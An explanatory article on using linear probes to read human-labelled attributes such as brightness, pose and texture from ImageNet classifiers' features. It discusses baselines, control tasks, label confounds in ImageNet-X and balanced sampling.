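# Linear decodability of human-interpretable attributes from supervised image classifiers

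## What it means to read an attribute from a classifier's features

An image classifier is a neural network that picks a label for a picture from a fixed list. In supervised training, people supply the right label for each training picture, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make its answers match those labels. The usual training set is ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A label such as "golden retriever" contains no information about how bright the photograph is or which way the dog faces. But the network turns the picture into a list of numbers before picking a label, and these numbers may encode the brightness or the pose as well as the breed.

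Researchers test whether an attribute can be read from a classifier's features by fitting a linear probe, a very simple model that predicts the attribute from those features. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul, Juhos and colleagues (2024) did this for two ImageNet classifiers and sixteen human-labelled attributes, and their probes beat guessing in most cases. How informative such a score is depends a good deal on what else could have produced it.

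### From a picture to a feature vector

Both networks in that test take a 224 × 224 pixel colour image as input, which is 150,528 numbers (three per pixel, for red, green and blue).

The older network, ResNet-50, comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* by He, Zhang and colleagues (2016). It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map of how strongly its pattern occurs at each position. The first layer produces 64 maps of 112 × 112 positions. Deeper in the network the maps become coarser and more numerous, and the last block produces 2,048 maps of 7 × 7. Each block adds its result to its input, $y = F(x) + x$, so it only has to learn a correction. The paper reports that this made very deep networks much easier to train. At the end, the network averages each map over its 49 positions, leaving 2,048 numbers, one per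 map.

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a design from *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It cuts the image into 196 square patches of 16 × 16 pixels and uses a linear map to turn each patch into a vector of 768 numbers. It then adds a second vector to each one to encode the patch's position. One extra vector, the class token, doesn't represent any patch. The 197 vectors pass through twelve layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes information between the vectors, and then a small network transforms each vector separately. The final state of the class token, 768 numbers, serves as the summary of the image.

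These 2,048 or 768 numbers are the image's features, or its representation. What remains of the network is the classification head. Writing $h$ for the feature vector, a linear head computes a score for each class $c$,

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c,$$

and a function called softmax turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{s_c} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which for a single picture is $-\log p_c$ for the correct class. So the only thing that training directly demands of the features is that weighted sums of them tell the classes apart. It makes no such demand for brightness or pose.

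### The linear probe

A linear probe takes the place of the head. The researcher runs each picture $i$ through the trained network, stores its feature vector $h_i$ and leaves the network's own weights frozen. Each picture also has a human answer $a_i$, which is 1 if the picture has the attribute and 0 if not. Logistic regression models the probability of a 1 as

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)}}$$

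and finds the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \left[ a_i \log p_i + (1 - a_i) \log (1 - p_i) \right] + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The sum is again the cross-entropy, this time for the attribute. The last term, the L2 penalty, grows with the size of the weights. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The fitted probe predicts that the attribute is present when $w \cdot h + b$ is above zero, so the boundary between its two predictions is flat in feature space.

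As a made-up example, a network has two features and is given six photographs. Three are dark, with features (2, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 4), and three are not, with features (1, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 5). No cut-off on either feature alone sorts more than four of the six correctly. The first feature minus the second sorts them all, since it is positive for the dark pictures and negative for the others. With a penalty strength $\lambda$ of about 0.78, logistic regression yields $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, which gives the picture at (2, 1) a 73% probability of being dark and the picture at (4, 2) 88%. Without the penalty, the weights would grow without limit, because doubling them always raises the probability the probe assigns to answers that are already right.

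Classifying all six training images correctly shows little, however. A flat boundary in 2,048 dimensions can perfectly separate 2,049 points in general position, however they are labeled, so a probe on ResNet-50 features can fit random labels if it has few enough images. The meaningful score is accuracy on held-out images, which were not used to fit the probe. Suppose the probe is tested on four new photographs, with dark ones at (3, 1) and (3, 4) and lighter ones at (1, 3) and (2, 5). It misclassifies the one at (3, 4) and gets the rest right, for an accuracy of 75%. Random guessing would do at least as well about 31% of the time, so a real test needs many more than four images.

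When the attribute is a quantity, such as measured brightness, the probe is a linear regression and the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (z_i - \hat{z}_i)^2}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar{z})^2},$$

where $z_i$ is the true value, $\hat{z}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{z}$ the mean. If four pictures have brightness 20, 40, 60 and 80 and the probe predicts 30, 40, 50 and 80, the squared errors add up to 200 against a total of 2,000, and $R^2$ is 0.9. Always predicting the mean gives 0. This is the forward $R^2$. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, also turn the regression round and measure the share of the variance in the features that the attributes explain, the reverse $R^2$. It can be low while the forward one is close to 1, if the attributes account for only a little of what varies in the features.

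### The first probes in vision

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes to computer vision in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, comparing them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Language researchers independently introduced the same method at about the same time. Alain and Bengio trained probes at successive layers to predict the ordinary class labels, rather than attributes, and see how the linear separability of the classes changed through the network.

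For ResNet-50, they averaged each feature map over its positions and trained a probe after each of the sixteen blocks. A probe on the input misclassified 99% of validation images, compared with 99.9% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. The error fell to 94% after the first block, 77% after the eighth, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. Inception v3, another ImageNet network, has layers with up to 426,320 features, too many for a practical probe, so they used 1,000 features picked at random from each layer. The error again fell steadily with depth.

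Some of the drop in error across ResNet-50's blocks may come from the probes, since the probe after the last block had 2,048 input features and the one after the first had only 256. But this cannot explain the whole drop, because error still fell by 26 points across blocks eight to thirteen, which all output 1,024 feature maps.

Each layer computes its output from the one before, so it cannot add information about the picture. In information theory, if $X \to Y \to Z$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$. Alain and Bengio argue that a network instead puts the information into a more usable form. They print a photograph of a lion next to a raw dump of image data. The dump contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. Similarly, the pixels already contain whatever the features contain about texture or pose, and a probe tests whether a single weighted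 sum can extract it.

Class is a special case, though, because the classifier is trained to make it decodable at the last layer. Alain and Bengio remarked that one could fit probes to other labels, and doing so extends their work to attributes. Their curves give no reason to expect that the decodability of brightness, for example, changes across the layers in the same way as that of class.

### What to compare a probe with

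The minimum accuracy a probe must beat on held-out images depends on how common the attribute is. If half the images have it, guessing scores 50%, so a probe that scores 80% beats the baseline. If only one image in a hundred has it, always answering "no" scores 99%. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, therefore counts the majority answer among the usual baselines, and Reizinger and colleagues resampled their images to an even split. A probe that beats this baseline by more than chance has found some regular connection between the features and the attribute, but that connection may have existed before the network processed the images.

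A linear probe can read some attributes directly from an image's pixels. Average brightness, for example, is a weighted sum of pixel values. Fitting the same kind of probe to the pixels identifies these attributes. A probe with 150,528 inputs is cumbersome, so Reizinger and colleagues first multiplied the pixels by a fixed random matrix that reduces them to 2,048 numbers while roughly preserving the distances between images. This also gives the pixel probe exactly as many weights as the probe on ResNet-50. If the probe on the network's features performs better than the pixel probe, the network's processing has made the attribute easier to read.

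A network whose weights still have their random starting values also transforms the pixels, and its features can be surprisingly good without any learning. In a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw the probes' error fall from 8% to 2% across the layers before the network was trained. In a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a random network only about 100 units wide gave a forward $R^2$ close to 1. The random-initialisation baseline therefore uses the same architecture with the same number of features and no training. If the trained network does better than this baseline, architecture and width alone do not explain its score.

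High accuracy could also come from the probe itself, which has hundreds or thousands of adjustable weights and is fitted to the correct labels. A simple check is to shuffle the attribute labels among the images and refit the probe. Held-out accuracy should drop to chance. If it stays above chance, something is wrong with the set-up, such as test images in the fitting set. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports such a check on networks trained on sequences of symbols. On a parity task (whether a count is odd or even), probes scored at least 99.97% with the real labels and between 49.8% and 50.2% with shuffled ones.

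Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a stricter test. They probed ELMo, a language network, for each word's part of speech. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept it fixed, so "dog" has the same arbitrary tag wherever it appears, including in held-out sentences. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, but a probe can memorise them if the vectors let it identify each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

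| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe scored a tenth of a point higher on the real task but could memorise far more, which is a good argument for keeping probes linear, although the linear probe also memorised a lot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task simply as random labels assigned to inputs, but the labels must also repeat across examples. If they were drawn afresh for each example, the probe could learn nothing that applied to held-out examples.

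An image version could assign an arbitrary yes or no to each object class instead of each word. A linear probe on ResNet-50 should do well because the features keep the classes apart, and a flat boundary in 2,048 dimensions can in general split 1,000 class centres into any two groups. So an attribute that tends to occur with certain classes could look decodable even if the features encoded only class.

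Selectivity is also an imperfect measure of the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the study, though the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper disputes the assumption that a representation cannot encode a random task. The objection seems right because the random tag depends only on the word, and the vector encodes the word's identity, so a high score on random tags partly reflects the vector.

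### Decodable, learned, used

Discussions of probes often conflate three claims. The weakest is that the attribute can be decoded. In John Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, this means that a function from a given family, such as linear functions, fitted in a given way on given data, predicts the property from the features on held-out examples, and does so better than from a baseline representation. Hewitt also warns against overly powerful probes, because if the features preserve everything in the input, a complex enough probe can find in them any property it could have found in the input itself. Such a probe's success does not show that the classifier has learned to recognise the property.

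The stronger claim that training made the attribute decodable requires evidence that a probe predicts it better from the trained network's features than from an untrained network's. Even then, the attribute may be a by-product of training that does not help with the task. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), who trained language networks on data in which some property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks' representations.

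A probe's accuracy does not show whether the network uses the attribute, because the researcher fits the probe separately, after training, and its accuracy does not depend on the network's answers. Testing for use requires changing the features and observing the output. Elazar and colleagues (2021), also in Belinkov's review, repeatedly fitted linear probes to a language model's representation, each time deleting the direction the probe had found. Removing properties that probes read with high accuracy did not always harm the model's performance much. By contrast, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) shifted a language model's representations in the direction that a probe for subject–verb agreement indicated, and the model improved on sentences designed to test agreement, so probes do sometimes find what a network uses.

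The two-feature network shows how a probe can read an attribute that has no effect on the predicted label. Suppose its head tells dogs from trucks by the sum of the two features. If darkening a photograph raises the first feature and lowers the second by the same amount, the probe's output changes but the sum and the label do not. The same can happen in ResNet-50. Its head compares the 2,048 features with 1,000 weight vectors, which leaves at least 1,048 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting any class score. A probe could read an attribute that lies entirely in those directions without error. ViT-B/16 has only 768 features, so a linear head with 1,000 weight vectors can respond to a change in any direction. An attribute is therefore likely to shift its scores at least slightly, and the remaining question is by how much.

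## Sixteen attributes and class decoded from two ImageNet classifiers

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* proves that training on class labels can, under certain conditions, make a network's features a linear function of the factors that produced the image. Reizinger and colleagues first checked this directly on synthetic images, whose factors they knew. For the final test, on photographs, they used human labels as proxies because the true factors are unknown.

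The labels come from *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), which covers all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and 12,000 of its training images. Each image has a yes-or-no label for each of sixteen attributes: pose, partial view, object blocking, person blocking, multiple objects, smaller, larger, brighter, darker, background, colour, shape, texture, pattern, style and subcategory. Reizinger and colleagues added a seventeenth label, "class", which is yes if the image's ImageNet class number, from 0 to 999, is below 500.

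### The design and the result

They fitted probes to five sets of features: the 2,048 features of a trained ResNet-50, the 768 of a trained ViT-B/16, the features of the same two architectures before training, and a random projection of the pixels to 2,048 numbers. With 17 labels, that makes 85 combinations. For each one, they fitted a logistic regression on 70% of the images with the Python library scikit-learn and measured its accuracy on the other 30%. They repeated this with ten random seeds. They had resampled the images to an even split for every label, so guessing scores 50%.

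An earlier version of the paper had a weaker design, without resampling, and compared each probe only with one fitted to shuffled labels. It scored both by accuracy, correlation and F1, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms. Shuffling destroys the connection between label and image, so a probe on real labels will beat one on shuffled labels even if the attribute was just as easy to read from the pixels. The final version, an oral presentation at the machine learning conference ICLR 2025, has the pixel and untrained baselines needed to check whether the attribute was already as easy to decode without training. Its figure caption still mentions a shuffled baseline, which is probably left over from the earlier version.

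The paper shows the accuracies only in that figure. For most labels, the probes on the trained networks were more than 50% accurate, and those on ResNet-50 were slightly more accurate than those on ViT-B/16. The probes could also decode "darker" and "brighter" from the pixels and from the untrained networks, so success on those two labels is not evidence of learning.

ResNet-50's lead is hard to interpret. Its probe has 2,048 inputs, compared with 768 for ViT-B/16, and the extra inputs give it more ways to fit an attribute. A fairer comparison would reduce both models' features to the same number. ResNet-50 was also used in defining the labels, which could favour it.

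### What the annotators compared

It is hard to tell how an image varies by looking at it alone, so Youbi Idrissi and colleagues showed each annotator an image next to three prototypes (typical images of the same class). The annotator ticked every attribute that made the image different from the prototypes, wrote a short description, and named the main difference in a word or so. In their printed example, which shows a cow, the annotator ticked pose, partial view, object blocking, smaller, background and colour, described the image as "cow in water at the beach", and gave the main difference as "beach, far-away".

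Each label is one trained annotator's judgement, though several people reviewed a subset of the images to check quality. Two people may well disagree about whether a sheep has a different texture from three other sheep, and even a perfect probe cannot predict which of them labelled the image. The highest possible accuracy is therefore below 100%, by an unknown amount that probably differs between attributes.

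Because the prototypes come from the same class, "darker" means darker than typical images of that class. Suppose the prototypes for a jellyfish have an average brightness of 60 and those for a ski slope 200. A photograph with a brightness of 120 is then brighter than usual if it shows a jellyfish and darker than usual if it shows a ski slope. A probe that reads only brightness must give the same answer for both. To get both right, it needs something like

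$$m_c - b(x),$$

where $b(x)$ is the brightness of the image and $m_c$ the typical brightness of its class. The features of a trained classifier carry information about the class, so a linear probe on them can approximate $m_c$ as well as $b(x)$. A trained network could therefore beat the pixels on "darker" without encoding brightness any better than the pixels do.

Half of the attributes have a different problem, which is that they record whether an example differs from the prototypes of its class but not how it differs. These attributes are colour, pose (which includes the object's position in the frame), background, shape, texture, pattern, style and subcategory. If the prototypes of a class are orange, for example, a red object and a yellow one are both positive for "colour". The positive examples then lie at the two ends of a line from red through orange to yellow, with the negative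 ones in the middle, so no single cut-off separates them.

Even if a network's features were an exact linear function of the true factors, a linear probe could fail on a label like this one, because the label is not a linear function of hue. A probe might also succeed by using something other than hue, such as a class whose members vary a lot in colour. Reizinger and colleagues point out that the labels are likely not the true factors, but still regard the result as support for the theorem. They also say that a proper test would need realistic images with every factor known, for example from rendered scenes. Their caution seems right, because neither a high nor a low score on these labels is strong evidence about whether the features are linear in the true factors.

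### The prototypes came from a ResNet-50

For each class, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose as prototypes the images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with the highest probability. What counts as "different" from a prototype therefore depends partly on one of the two architectures in the probing experiment.

To defend the choice, they tested 115 models more accurate than ResNet-50, found that these classified the prototypes correctly 99.4% of the time on average, and concluded that all good models agree on the prototypes. The check shows that the prototypes are easy images, but a class may have dozens of images that every good model gets right, so another model might have ranked a different three first.

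Selecting the prototypes with a ResNet-50 could help the probe on ResNet-50. A classifier assigns a high probability to the right class when an image's features align strongly with that class's weight vector and weakly with the others. The prototypes are therefore extreme points in the feature space of the ResNet-50 that selected them. Images that look different from the prototypes may tend to lie closer to the boundaries between classes, and a probe could use that tendency to predict that an annotator ticked at least one attribute.

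Some attributes move images closer to the decision boundaries than others do, so closeness to a boundary could help tell one attribute from another. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that texture, occlusion and subcategory were 2.02 to 2.11 times as common among misclassified images as among images in general. A probe for "texture" could therefore gain some accuracy just by detecting images that are hard to classify.

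The effect is probably modest. The annotators saw only pictures, and three images are a small part of what determines a label. ViT-B/16 was not used to choose the prototypes, and its probes did nearly as well. Having people relabel some of the images with randomly picked prototypes would test this directly.

### Accuracies from a follow-up

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026), a later paper with two of the same authors, reports numbers for the same 17 labels. It probes three ViT-B/16 networks trained on the ImageNet images, one each with LeJEPA, DINO and iBOT. These methods are self-supervised, meaning they learn from images without class labels. LeJEPA trains a network to give similar features to two altered views of one image while keeping the overall distribution of the features close to a Gaussian.

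Klindt and colleagues reduced every set of features to 64 numbers before fitting the probes. For LeJEPA they used the outputs of the layer its training objective applies to, and for the other networks they used the features' coordinates along the 64 directions in which they vary most. This makes the comparison between methods a little uneven, and they note that the reduction discards proportionally more from DINO and iBOT. The table gives accuracy on balanced test images for the nine labels with more than 1,000 balanced examples.

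| Label | LeJEPA | DINO | iBOT | Untrained ViT-B/16 | Projected pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 86.5% | 66.6% | 74.1% | 62.0% | 58.5% |
| Shape | 73.7% | 59.0% | 66.1% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| Subcategory | 72.0% | 60.4% | 64.8% | 55.4% | 50.2% |
| Pattern | 67.4% | 59.3% | 61.8% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Smaller | 65.1% | 61.8% | 66.3% | 52.9% | 53.8% |
| Partial view | 62.9% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 50.7% | 50.6% |
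| Colour | 61.6% | 57.1% | 58.0% | 54.4% | 52.6% |
| Pose | 60.5% | 55.9% | 58.3% | 53.0% | 51.6% |
| Background | 59.4% | 55.9% | 57.0% | 53.2% | 51.7% |

These numbers give an idea of how decodable the labels are, but they can't replace the missing numbers on the supervised networks, which had more features and were trained differently. Accuracy from the untrained network and from the pixels is seldom far above 50%, and the trained networks beat both on almost every label. Most of the accuracies are still low. On pose and background, the best of the three networks is right about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%.

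Training made the largest difference to class, shape and subcategory. LeJEPA beat the untrained network by 18.5 points on shape but by only 6.2 on background. On texture, which had fewer examples, it scored 66.4% against the untrained network's 54.8%. Shape and texture plausibly gain from training because they help to tell objects apart, but LeJEPA was trained without class labels. If the supervised networks also beat their untrained versions on shape and texture, that would show that training helped, but not whether the class labels were responsible. Testing the effect of the labels requires a network with the same architecture and images but a different training objective, and the ImageNet-X experiment on the two classifiers did not include one.

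A probe with a hidden layer of 256 units scored only one to three points higher than the linear probe for every network. The gap may be small because a linear probe can recover almost all the information about these attributes in the 64 numbers, or because both probes are close to the limit set by noisy labels. Klindt and colleagues mention the second possibility and draw no conclusion about the networks from the gap.

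Scores on pose and background may be low partly because each label marks only the main difference in an image. Annotators ticked these two attributes for most images, so Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also derived a single "top factor" for each image. They used a language model to turn the annotator's description and the ticked attributes into vectors, and the attribute closest to the description became the top factor. The follow-up appears to use these top-factor labels. Its balanced sample for "darker" has 230 images, about twice the 123 validation images with "darker" as their top factor, whereas annotators had ticked "darker" for 515.

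With top-factor labels, an image can be a negative example for pose even if its pose is unusual. Annotators ticked pose for 39,862 validation images, but it is the top factor for only 15,031 of them, so the other 24,831 count as negatives. A probe on pose therefore has to predict whether the annotator's description was mostly about pose, among images most of which have an unusual pose. It could have 60% accuracy on that task even if the features contain a good deal of information about pose.

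### Projecting 150,528 pixels to 2,048 numbers

Reizinger and colleagues justify their random projection of the pixels in a footnote, with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about distances. If the projection matrix has independent Gaussian entries, suitably scaled, then the probability that it changes any squared distance between $n$ images by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ is at most

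$$n^2 \exp\left(-k\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4} - \frac{\varepsilon^3}{6}\right)\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions after the projection. The original number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. For $k = 2{,}048$ and 100 images, all squared distances stay within about 18% of their true values with 99% probability. For 30,000 images the figure is about 25%, so the guarantee weakens only slowly.

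With few training images, this is enough to make the projected baseline a reasonable substitute for a probe on all the pixels. The weight vector of a logistic regression with an L2 penalty is always a weighted sum of the training images, $w = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$. Its score for a new image $x$ is therefore

$$w \cdot x + b = \sum_i \alpha_i \,(x_i \cdot x) + b,$$

which depends on the pixels only through the products $x_i \cdot x$. The projection reproduces each product with a typical error of 2 to 3% of the two vectors' lengths multiplied together. A full pixel probe fitted to 100 images can also use at most 100 independent directions, and 2,048 random directions leave plenty of room for them.

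With many images, a full pixel probe could find weaker patterns, and the projection may hide these. Take an attribute that depends on one particular weighted sum of pixels, and let $s$ be the share of the total pixel variance that lies in that direction. If the rest of the variance is spread over many other directions, the best linear prediction from the $k$ projected numbers has roughly

$$R^2 \approx \frac{ks}{ks + 1 - s}.$$

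A direction with 10% of the variance can be decoded with an $R^2$ above 0.99. For a direction with 0.01% of the variance, the $R^2$ is only about 0.17, even though a probe on the original pixels could decode it exactly given enough training images.

In the follow-up's samples, twelve of the 17 labels have fewer than 2,048 images for fitting, and the projection should do little harm there. For the other five (class, pose, background, colour and pattern), a low score from projected pixels does not rule out a better linear readout from all the pixels. A fine stripe pattern, for example, usually accounts for very little of the variance in an image. But its position also varies between photographs, so a fixed weighted sum of pixels would probably detect it poorly with or without the projection.

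### Why brightness needs no learning

The mean brightness of an image with pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_D$ is

$$b(x) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} x_j = w \cdot x, \qquad w = \left(\tfrac{1}{D}, \dots, \tfrac{1}{D}\right).$$

Mean brightness is already a linear probe, with the same weight on every pixel. Counting green more than blue, as the human eye does, changes the weights but keeps the function linear. It also stays linear after the usual preprocessing, which subtracts a constant from each colour channel and divides by another. The random projection preserves mean brightness well because this one direction contains a sizeable share of the variance, since neighbouring pixels and the three colour channels tend to get lighter and darker together.

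An untrained network also preserves information about brightness. A convolutional filter with random weights computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it, and its weights almost never add up to exactly zero, so its output changes when the whole image gets lighter. ResNet-50 then sets negative values to zero and repeats such steps. At its usual starting values it adds no offsets, so halving all its inputs would halve all 2,048 features. Preprocessing breaks this exact proportionality because it gives black a nonzero value, but the features still depend on brightness. More generally, Kutluozen and colleagues show that with enough random features, almost any smooth function of the input becomes linearly readable.

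The follow-up gives reason not to expect too much from this. Its untrained ViT-B/16 scored 70.0% on "darker", more than the trained DINOv2 (64.3%) and DINOv3 (62.0%), both of which learned from far larger collections of images. But the projected pixels scored only 52.0%, even though mean brightness is a linear function of the pixels. The probe was fitted on about 130 images, with only 64 projected numbers for each. It also could not decode the class well from those numbers, and "darker" is relative to the class. A brightness label measured directly from the pixels would not depend on the class. If the probe still failed, that would suggest a fault in the baseline.

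### Splitting a thousand classes in two

The networks learned to name 1,000 classes, and the "class" label divides these into two groups by their position in a list. A linear probe can reproduce almost any division of 1,000 well-separated classes, so its success on this label provides little information about the features.

The information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many divisions a flat boundary can make. For $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, in general position (no accidental alignments), the number is

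$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

out of $2^n$. Four points in a plane, for example, have 16 possible divisions, and a straight line can make 14 of them. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the divisions that put diagonally opposite corners together.

The formula implies that a flat boundary can make nearly every division of the class means, which are the average feature vectors of the 1,000 classes. In ResNet-50's 2,048 dimensions, it can make every division. In ViT-B/16's 768 dimensions, the share it can make equals the probability of getting at most 768 heads in 999 tosses of a fair coin. The expected number of heads is about 500, so fewer than one division in $10^{60}$ is impossible.

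Individual images scatter around these means, so accuracy may not be perfect. A boundary between two similar dog breeds will misclassify some of their images. But the classifier's training pulls the classes apart, and an image close to its class mean usually falls on the same side of the boundary as the mean.

The actual division is also much easier than a random one. Classes 0 to 397 in ImageNet's list are animals, and the objects that follow are in alphabetical order. The group below 500 therefore contains all 398 kinds of animal and 102 kinds of object. A probe that could only tell animals from everything else would misclassify only the 102 object classes in that group, for an accuracy of about 90%.

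This probably explains why the label remained decodable in the follow-up. In 64 dimensions, a flat boundary can produce almost none of the possible divisions of 1,000 means, yet LeJEPA reached 86.5%. Even the untrained network reached 62.0%, perhaps because photographs of animals and objects differ in background and colour.

Splitting the images at random makes the task even easier. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of each class, so nearly every class appears in both the fitting set and the test set, and the probe only has to learn which group each class belongs to. Fitting the probe to images from 700 classes and testing it on the other 300 would remove this advantage. A probe that still succeeded would have found something the classes in each group share, most likely being animals or being objects.

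## What balanced sampling controls and what it leaves in

Annotators marked some ImageNet-X attributes for most images and others for hardly any. Of the 50,000 validation images, 39,862 differ from the prototypes in pose. Only 515 are darker, 390 larger and 95 brighter, and a person blocks the object in 105. Answering "not darker" for every image is therefore right 99% of the time.

With a label this uneven, a probe that always gives the more common answer could reach about 99% accuracy, the same as a good probe. Reizinger and colleagues resampled the data to an even split, so a probe that always gives the same answer is only 50% accurate.

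Both the training images and the test images need an even split between darker images and others. If only the training images are balanced, always predicting "not darker" still scores 99% on the test images. If only the test images are balanced, the probe's offset is wrong for them. The training images then include 96 that are not darker for every one that is, so a logistic regression fitted to them predicts "darker" only when the features are at least 96 times as likely for a darker image as for another. It would predict "not darker" for nearly every test image and score close to 50%, even if the features contained a good deal of information about darkness.

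The table shows how many images are left after keeping every image with the rarer label, drawing an equal number with the other label, and fitting the probe on 70% of the total. The last column is the standard error of a single test score for a probe that performs at chance.

| Attribute | Images with it | Best constant answer | Training images | Test images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
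| Pose | 39,862 | 79.7% | 14,193 | 6,083 | 0.6 points |
| Darker | 515 | 99.0% | 721 | 309 | 2.8 points |
| Larger | 390 | 99.2% | 546 | 234 | 3.3 points |
| Person blocking | 105 | 99.8% | 147 | 63 | 6.3 points |
| Brighter | 95 | 99.8% | 133 | 57 | 6.6 points |

### Undersampling, oversampling and class weights

The method in the table is undersampling, which discards 98% of the images for "darker". Vittayakorn, Umeda and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Attribute Discovery with Neural Activations*, used undersampling to find which of the 250 most common adjectives in online clothing listings describe something visible. For each adjective, they drew equal numbers of pictures with and without it and fitted a logistic regression to 9,568 activations of an ImageNet classifier. Balancing made the accuracies comparable between common and rare words, and the accuracies had a correlation of 0.74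 with people's judgements of how visual each word was.

Oversampling instead repeats each darker image about 96 times. This keeps all the data, but the images must be copied after the split into training and test sets. Otherwise nearly every darker test image also has a copy in the training set, and the probe can score well by memorizing them. Near-duplicates can cause a similar problem. Vittayakorn and colleagues removed about 40% of their clothing products for this reason, after seeing severe overfitting when those products were included.

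Weighting the classes has the same effect on the fit as copying images. The researcher multiplies each darker image's term in the loss by 96, then scores the probe by averaging its accuracy on darker images and its accuracy on the rest. A probe that always gives the same answer again scores 50%. For "brighter", this test would use about 28 positive images and 15,000 negative ones, and the standard error would fall from 6.6 percentage points to 4.7 because the negatives would contribute almost no noise.

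Reizinger and colleagues do not specify which sampling method they used. The follow-up by Klindt and colleagues probably undersampled top-factor labels, since oversampling would have produced nearly 100,000 images for "darker" instead of 230. If the original experiment did the same, "brighter" had 45 positive images and about 27 test images, with a standard error of 9.6 points.

### A confound in a balanced sample

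Label balancing controls how often an attribute occurs, but not what occurs with it. *X-Factor* (2025) retells a possibly apocryphal story about a tank classifier that had perfect test accuracy but failed on real-world examples, because every picture of a tank in the dataset contained clouds and no other picture did. Using equal numbers of pictures with and without tanks would not have removed this correlation.

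A probe can also score well on a balanced sample without detecting the attribute being tested. Suppose a sample has 100 darker images and 100 others, and that 80 of the darker images and 20 of the others show animals. A probe that detects only animals, and labels images with animals "darker" and the rest "not darker", is correct for 80 images in each group. Its accuracy is 80%, although it has no information about brightness.

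Joint balancing removes this advantage. The smallest of the four groups (darker animals, darker objects, other animals, other objects) has 20 images, so the researcher keeps 20 from each. The probe now labels all 40 animals "darker" and all 40 objects "not darker". Half of each set of labels is correct, so its accuracy is 50%. This discards 120 of the 200 images, though weighting the four groups equally would avoid discarding any.

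Joint balancing prevents a probe from succeeding with class alone, but class can still help. It should help with "darker", because that label is relative to the class and a probe can use class as a reference point for brightness.

### Correlations among attributes and with object groups

ImageNet-X has confounds of this kind. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues sorted the 1,000 classes into 17 object groups, such as dog, bird and furniture, and found that how often each attribute varies depends on the group. Dogs differ from their prototypes more often in pose and background than other objects do, and less often in pattern, colour, size, shape and subcategory. Commodities, which include clothing and home appliances, differ more often in pattern and colour and less often in pose.

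They describe some pairs of attributes as "slightly correlated", and the correlations across all 50,000 images are indeed small. But balancing a rare attribute makes its correlation with other attributes matter more. Let $p_A$ be the share of all images with attribute $A$, let $s_A = \sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)}$, define $s_B$ in the same way for a second attribute $B$, and let $r$ be the correlation between them. In a sample balanced for $A$, a probe that reads $B$ perfectly and nothing else has an accuracy of

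$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|r|\, s_B}{2\, s_A}.$$

As $A$ becomes rarer, $s_A$ falls and this accuracy rises. The next table applies the formula to correlations from the 2023 conference version of *ImageNet-X: Understanding Model Mistakes with Factor of Variation Annotations*. For dogs, it uses the 118 ImageNet classes that are dog breeds.

| Balanced attribute | What the probe reads instead | Correlation | Resulting accuracy |
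|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Partial view | 0.177 | 67% |
| Colour | Pattern | 0.213 | 61% |
| Shape | Subcategory | 0.133 | 59% |
| Pattern | Dog or not | −0.169 | 56% |
| Pose | Dog or not | 0.102 | 54% |

An object that fills the frame often extends beyond it, so "larger" is correlated with partial view. The correlation of 0.177 implies that about 37% of the larger images also show a partial view, compared with under 3% of the rest. A probe could therefore score well above chance on "larger" by detecting cropped objects. Actual probes detect the correlated attribute imperfectly, so they would gain less than the table suggests.

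"Darker" has no correlation above 0.03 with any object group. Even so, a correlation of 0.03 with a group that contains a tenth of the images would let a probe score 54%. The 17 groups are also coarse, and the rate of darker images could vary much more among the 1,000 classes.

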